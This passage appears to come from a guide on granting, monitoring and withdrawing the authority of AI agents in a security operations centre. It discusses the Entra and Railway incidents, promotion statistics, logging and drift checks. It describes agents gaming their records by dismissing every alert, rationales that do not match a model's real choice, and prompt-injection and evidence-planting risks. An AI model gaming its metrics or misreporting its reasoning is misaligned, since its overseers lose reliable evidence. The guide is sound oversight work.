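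Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each agent keeps to its own part and leaves the overall result to others. Teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice harm or fix it. Statistically, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap but only 16% of the gap in the news task, where the link could be due to chance. The researchers observed the behaviours without controlling them, so even the 84% figure does not prove that they caused the gap.

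Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. Neither did telling coders to escalate safety concerns to the manager, since an agent that never tests the whole system has little to escalate. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the software, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points on average. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. In the news task, the safety lead alone made almost no difference, but the lead and specification together improved the safety score by about 9 points.

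None of the tasks involved a SOC, an attacker or a decision due within minutes, so the gains may not be the same size in a SOC. But a SOC divides work in a similar way and faces a similar conflict between safety and cost. One agent scores the alert, another isolates the server and a third restores services, but it's possible that none of them checks whether payroll still runs. Making one agent responsible for that check takes little effort, though the accountable person still answers for the outcome.

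It is harder to decide how much power to give that agent. The study's safety lead could change anyone's work. In a SOC, that would require credentials for every tool, which would make the agent a valuable target for prompt injection. A safety lead that could only pause other agents and call the incident lead would be safer to deploy, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test one. Their reviewers, who could withhold approval but not fix the work themselves, did not reliably close the gap.

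## Widening, withdrawing and undoing an agent's authority

When an agent isolates the wrong laptop, the SOC can reconnect the laptop, reduce the agent's authority, or do both. If it only reconnects the laptop, the agent can still isolate another one on the same faulty evidence. Reducing the agent's authority prevents this, but someone still has to reconnect the first laptop.

The accountable person should lower an agent's grant when its mistakes are more frequent or more harmful than the grant allowed for, not after every mistake. With the laptop costs used earlier, an agent should isolate a laptop without asking whenever the probability of an attack is above 16%. If it isolated 20 laptops, each with an accurate 60% probability of an attack, it would be wrong about eight times while doing what the accountable person wanted.

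### Releasing a machine, address or account

The table shows one way to organise releases.

| Action to undo | Who may release | What to check first | What harm remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Analyst for a laptop, incident lead for a server | The detection was wrong or the cause is gone, and no other hold applies | Lost work, missed backups, services that need restarting |
| Block | Incident lead, with whoever runs the firewall | What the rule stops today, and whether other tools hold a copy | Lost orders and messages |
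| Disable | Analyst, once the help desk has confirmed the person's identity | The intruder no longer has a working password or a registered phone | Missed deadlines, failed scheduled jobs |

Some isolated machines cannot be reconnected with a click. Microsoft's *Take response actions on a device* warns that a machine using a web proxy might not recover from full isolation. A machine that sends all its traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) cannot reach Defender's cloud service once isolated. If an isolated Windows machine stops responding, an administrator can download a script that forces its release, but the script works only on that machine and expires after three days. A SOC should therefore test releasing a machine on each kind of network before letting an agent isolate machines there.

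Defender also keeps trying for up to three days to isolate a machine that is switched off. If an analyst clears the case on Saturday but doesn't cancel the isolation order, the machine could be cut off from the network when its owner starts it on Monday morning. Isolating a server that runs Microsoft's Hyper-V cuts off every virtual machine on it, so the person releasing the server has to check all of them.

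Blocks need a different check because the traffic they match changes over time. GitHub's *When protections outlive their purpose* describes emergency rules that the company added during past attacks and never removed. By the time users complained, the rules were wrongly refusing 3 or 4 of every 100,000 requests. Engineers had to trace the refusals through several layers of infrastructure with different log formats to find the rules responsible. GitHub now intends to treat emergency rules as temporary unless somebody documents a decision to keep them. An agent can follow the same policy by setting an end date whenever it creates a block.

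The main danger in re-enabling a disabled account is the old password. Microsoft points out that an intruder who still has it could use it as soon as the account works again. The help desk should set a new password first, even if the employee is in a hurry.

### The Microsoft Entra lockouts of April 2025

Microsoft Entra ID, which signs people in to Microsoft 365 and other online services, estimates the risk that an intruder has taken over an account. Customers can set rules that refuse sign-ins when the risk is high. In April 2025, false alerts from Entra locked people out at many organisations, though no AI agent appears to have been involved.

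Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) describes how its writer could not sign in to Teams on the morning of Saturday 19 April. The audit log showed that at 05:01 UTC a component called MACE Credential Revocation had cancelled the account's sign-in tokens. Microsoft had added the component to the customer's directory less than two minutes earlier. Entra now listed the account as having leaked credentials.

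Other administrators soon discussed the lockouts on Reddit. One had about half a dozen blocked accounts, all with a second sign-in check and no other sign of risk, according to TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* (2025). Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) adds that the lockouts also affected people who sign in without a password, which made a leaked password an unlikely cause.

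Microsoft's support team said the company had found some users' refresh tokens on Friday 18 April in internal logs that should have held only data about the tokens. A refresh token keeps a user signed in, so a thief could use one to get into the account. Microsoft cancelled the tokens as a precaution, which "inadvertently generated alerts" that the users' credentials might be compromised. It had no indication that anyone had gained unauthorised access to the tokens.

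Many administrators blamed the new component. Microsoft didn't mention it in its statement, but both explanations could be true if Microsoft used the component to cancel the tokens, as the audit log suggests.

One administrator received an error code for a sign-in blocked by a conditional access policy, which is a rule the customer sets. So in at least some organisations, Microsoft's false alert probably triggered a lockout rule that the customer had approved. A customer who sets such a rule allows staff to be locked out based on Microsoft's risk score, so errors in the score lead to wrong containment decisions.

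The total number of lockouts is unknown. Microsoft wrote that the logged tokens belonged to "a small percentage of users" and that it had notified every affected customer, but it gave no count. The date is also uncertain. Microsoft put the alerts between 4 am and 9 am UTC on 20 April, which is a day later than the audit log and probably wrong. SOCRadar (2025) dates the first lockouts to around 19 April. Field Effect's *Issue in Microsoft's "leaked credentials" feature triggers widespread lockouts* (2025) puts them on the evening of 18 April, which matches the audit log if the evening was in western North America.

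Administrators could restore access by marking a user as safe, but a real leak would have produced the same alert. Petri therefore recommends checking when Entra last updated the user's risk and clearing only the accounts affected by this incident. Microsoft's stated times had the wrong date, so an administrator who relied on them would not have cleared the account blocked at 05:01 on 19 April. Resetting the password is safe whether the alert is true or false, and a writer at Office 365 for IT Pros did this despite suspecting a false alarm.

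Customers also struggled to find out what had happened. The writer saw no notice on Microsoft's service health page, and support staff told another administrator that the cause was a regional outage, although nobody had reported one. A SOC whose supplier can trigger lockouts needs a way to pause the rule itself, because it may have to decide whether to do so before the supplier explains the cause.

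### Access restored in nine minutes, service in eight hours

A second case shows how much harm can remain after a release. On 19 May 2026, an automated action by Google Cloud suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts software for other businesses. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) puts the suspension at 22:20 UTC, although Railway's monitoring had raised an alarm ten minutes earlier. Google restored access to the account at 22:29.

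Restoring access to Railway's suspended Google Cloud account did not restart its services. Railway's storage disks were all ready by 23:54, but its network did not carry traffic again until 01:38. The company then had to hold back queued work to avoid overloading its systems, and GitHub began limiting Railway's requests because so many arrived at once. The outage lasted about eight hours, during which customers could not retrieve their own backups, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026).

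Railway calls the suspension a mistake, and Google had not explained it publicly when InfoQ reported on it. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that Google was responding to a surge in abuse such as cryptocurrency mining and had warned affected users. Railway's report describes no advance contact with customers. The evidence that the suspension was wrongful is therefore one-sided, but recovery was slow whether or not the suspension was justified. Before letting an agent isolate a shared server, a SOC should write down the order in which dependent services have to restart.

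### From observing to acting within limits

A SOC can widen an agent's authority in four stages, separately for each kind of action. In the first stage, the agent works on live cases and records what it would have done, but analysts do not see its choices. The other three stages match autonomy levels described earlier: advice only, action after approval, and action within set limits.

Observing gives the cleanest comparison, because analysts reach their own decisions without the agent's influence. Once they see its recommendations, their agreement is weaker evidence, since they may be following the advice. Acting with approval tests what the earlier stages can't, such as whether the isolation command works and how long a release takes. The fourth stage should start small, perhaps with two laptops an hour in one office.

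Elastic's *The future of governing AI agents* recommends a similar path, in which a person approves every consequential action at first and the SOC relaxes that requirement as evidence accumulates. Although Elastic sells security software, it acknowledges that approvals are weak evidence, citing Anthropic figures showing that users of the coding agent Claude Code approved 93% of its permission requests. An approval shows only that a reviewer let an action through, so the SOC still has to investigate whether the action was correct.

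### What a clean quarter proves

The sample row in the Security Autonomy Matrix lists three months of accurate isolations as grounds for letting the agent isolate computers without approval. The strength of that evidence depends on how many isolations the agent carried out in those months.

If an agent's true error rate is r, the chance that n independent actions are all correct is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of r at which this chance falls to 5%:

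(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so the bound is

r ≈ 3/n

| Actions, all correct | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The approximation fails for very small n, so the table uses the exact formula. A SOC that isolates ten computers a month has 30 cases after a quarter. If all were correct, they rule out only error rates above about 10%. Reaching 300 cases without a mistake would take two and a half years. One error among the 300 would raise the upper bound on the error rate to about 1.6%.

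Whether 10% is good enough depends on the target. With the earlier figures, isolating a laptop is worthwhile even when most isolations are wrong, so 30 correct ones are more than enough. If a wrongful lockout would do more than 99 times the harm that a correct one prevents, even 300 correct lockouts are too few. A promotion rule should therefore set a number of cases for each kind of target instead of a length of time.

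Repeating the test also gives an agent more chances to pass by luck. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time has a 21% chance of getting all 30 isolations right in a quarter, and a 62% chance of doing so in at least one quarter of the year. If one such quarter is enough to earn promotion, the agent will probably be promoted within the year without having improved.

An agent can also keep a clean record by doing very little. Elastic gives the example of an agent that dismisses every alert as false and so never reaches an approval gate. The record should count every proposal, including those that reviewers reject, because counting only the actions that go ahead can hide errors. If an agent proposes 40 isolations and analysts reject ten bad ones, the remaining 30 may all be correct, although a quarter of the proposals were wrong.

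### Servers, new attacks and shared causes

A clean record on laptops is little evidence that an agent will isolate servers correctly. If 28 of the quarter's 30 isolations were of laptops and two were of servers, the upper bound on its error rate for servers is 78%. The true rate may well be lower, but the SOC has almost no evidence either way.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Thirty isolations during one phishing campaign may all rest on the same malicious file, which would make them closer to one test than to 30. The calculation also assumes that future cases resemble past ones, but intruders change their methods, partly to avoid detection. Conditions can also change abruptly, as in the Entra lockouts. A customer's lockout rule could have worked perfectly for a year and still failed that morning, because the fault lay in a process that Microsoft had only just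 run.

### Replay, simulation and shadow running

Replay means running the agent on closed cases whose answers the SOC knows. It can cover 300 cases in a day, including every server incident of the past few years. Elastic suggests repeating the run first without the agent's knowledge base and then without its investigation tools. If removing the knowledge base doesn't change the results, the agent either doesn't need it or isn't using it properly.

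Replay also has limits. Old cases contain only the records somebody kept, so the agent may request data that isn't in the archive. Some of the verdicts on closed cases may be wrong, and the intruder in an old case can't react to what the agent does.

In a simulation, the intruder can react, and the SOC can stage events it hopes never to see, such as an attack on its only domain controller. The results depend on how closely the simulation resembles the real network. A simulation is more useful for finding dangerous behaviour than for estimating an error rate, because one bad isolation is reason enough to keep the approval gate.

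Shadow running is the observing stage applied to a new agent or version, much like Microsoft's audit mode for its detectors. It tests the agent on current attacks and the SOC's own telemetry, but it produces evidence only as fast as real incidents occur and does not test the effects of containment. Somebody must also investigate cases where the shadow agent would have isolated a machine that analysts had cleared, since the agent may have been right.

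None of these cases should simply be added to the live total. Three hundred correct replays are evidence of an error rate below 1% only for cases like the ones replayed.

### Demotion after errors

Under the sample row, an agent needs human approval for isolations again after it makes two false ones in a quarter. Because this limit is a fixed count, a busy agent can lose its authority far more often than a less accurate agent that acts rarely. An agent that makes 200 isolations a quarter with a 1% error rate has about a 60% chance of making two or more mistakes, compared with 8% for an agent that makes five isolations with a 10% error rate.

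A fairer trigger compares mistakes with the rate that the accountable person accepted. If that rate is 1% and the agent isolates 200 machines a quarter, six or more mistakes would happen by chance in fewer than 2% of quarters, so six is good evidence that something has gone wrong. Severe mistakes need a separate trigger. One wrongful isolation of a domain controller is enough to suspend the grant that allowed it until somebody understands the cause.

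Promotion should always need the accountable person's approval, but demotion can be automatic, since waiting for a meeting leaves a faulty agent at work. If two false isolations trigger a demotion, an intruder who knows this could plant evidence to cause them, then attack at night when approvals are slow. The SOC can limit this risk by withdrawing only the affected part of the agent's authority, such as isolations based on one detection rule, and by having extra reviewers on call after any demotion.

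### Expiry and new models

Triggers work only if somebody notices the event, so grants also need an end date. Under the Security Autonomy Matrix, when a grant that lets an agent act alone expires, the agent needs human approval to act until the accountable person renews the grant. The agent keeps working, and the extra approvals remind people to review its recent record. Grants should expire during working hours, with several weeks' warning, because one that lapses at midnight on a Saturday could slow the response to a real attack.

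A SOC should review an agent's authority as soon as its underlying model changes. Elastic argues that the agent can still be trusted after the change if the SOC keeps its investigation method in written, versioned instructions outside the model, because the SOC then only has to check that the new model follows them. Written instructions make behaviour easier to test, but a model can follow every step and still isolate a machine it should have left alone. In Barnes's OpenSec simulator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a wrong containment action in about twice as many episodes as its predecessor.

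Comparing the old and new versions of a model side by side reduces the work of checking the new one. If both versions replay the same 300 cases and choose the same action in 288, the SOC can concentrate on the other 12 and on any cases involving servers. Until it has reviewed those cases, it could let the agent keep its authority over laptops with a lower hourly limit and require approval for everything else. The SOC also needs the supplier to agree to announce model changes, because otherwise it may not know that a check is needed.

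### What the log must contain

To judge an action afterwards, a reviewer needs to reconstruct what the agent knew at the time.

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Was the agent allowed to act? | Its identity, model version and the grant in force |
| What did it know? | Copies of the records it read, with the times they were created and received |
| Why this target and action? | The target's recorded purpose, the estimated probability, the alternatives and any failed checks |
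| Who approved it? | The approver, the time and whether they opened the evidence |
| What happened? | The command, the security tool's reply and the target's actual state |
| How did it end? | Who released it and why, when service returned, and the final verdict |

Copies matter because the original logs may be gone by the time of the review. Elastic also suggests keeping the explanations that the agent considered and rejected. These can help reviewers find a missed possibility, but a model can write a convincing reason that had little to do with its choice. The queries it ran and the answers it received are stronger evidence.

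The log should include decisions to do nothing. Without them, nobody can tell whether an agent missed an attack or never received the alert.

### What to measure

The SOC should count false containments as a share of actions, separately for laptops, servers and accounts. Missed containments are much harder to count. Suppose an agent leaves 10,000 alerts alone in a month, and analysts recheck a random 300 and find no attacks. The same 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1%, so the agent could still have missed 100 attacks. The SOC should therefore also look back for alerts the agent dismissed whenever it discovers an intrusion by other means.

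Time to release should run from containment until the service works again. Railway's suspension lasted nine minutes if measured only until access was restored. The average can hide the worst cases, so the SOC should also report the longest time to release.

The SOC should follow up on overrides, in which a person reverses or rejects the agent's decision, to establish who was right. A rise in overrides may mean that the agent has got worse or that analysts have stopped trusting it. Even if overrides fall to zero, the agent may still be making mistakes that reviewers miss, so the SOC should keep testing reviewers with planted mistakes.

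Drift is the difference between the permissions in the grant and those that the tools enforce. A SOC can look for it by comparing the two each month, and by using the agent's credential to try a forbidden action on a test machine. It should also measure how long each demotion takes to take effect. If the accountable person withdraws a grant on Monday and the credential still works until Thursday, the agent can keep isolating computers for three days without permission.
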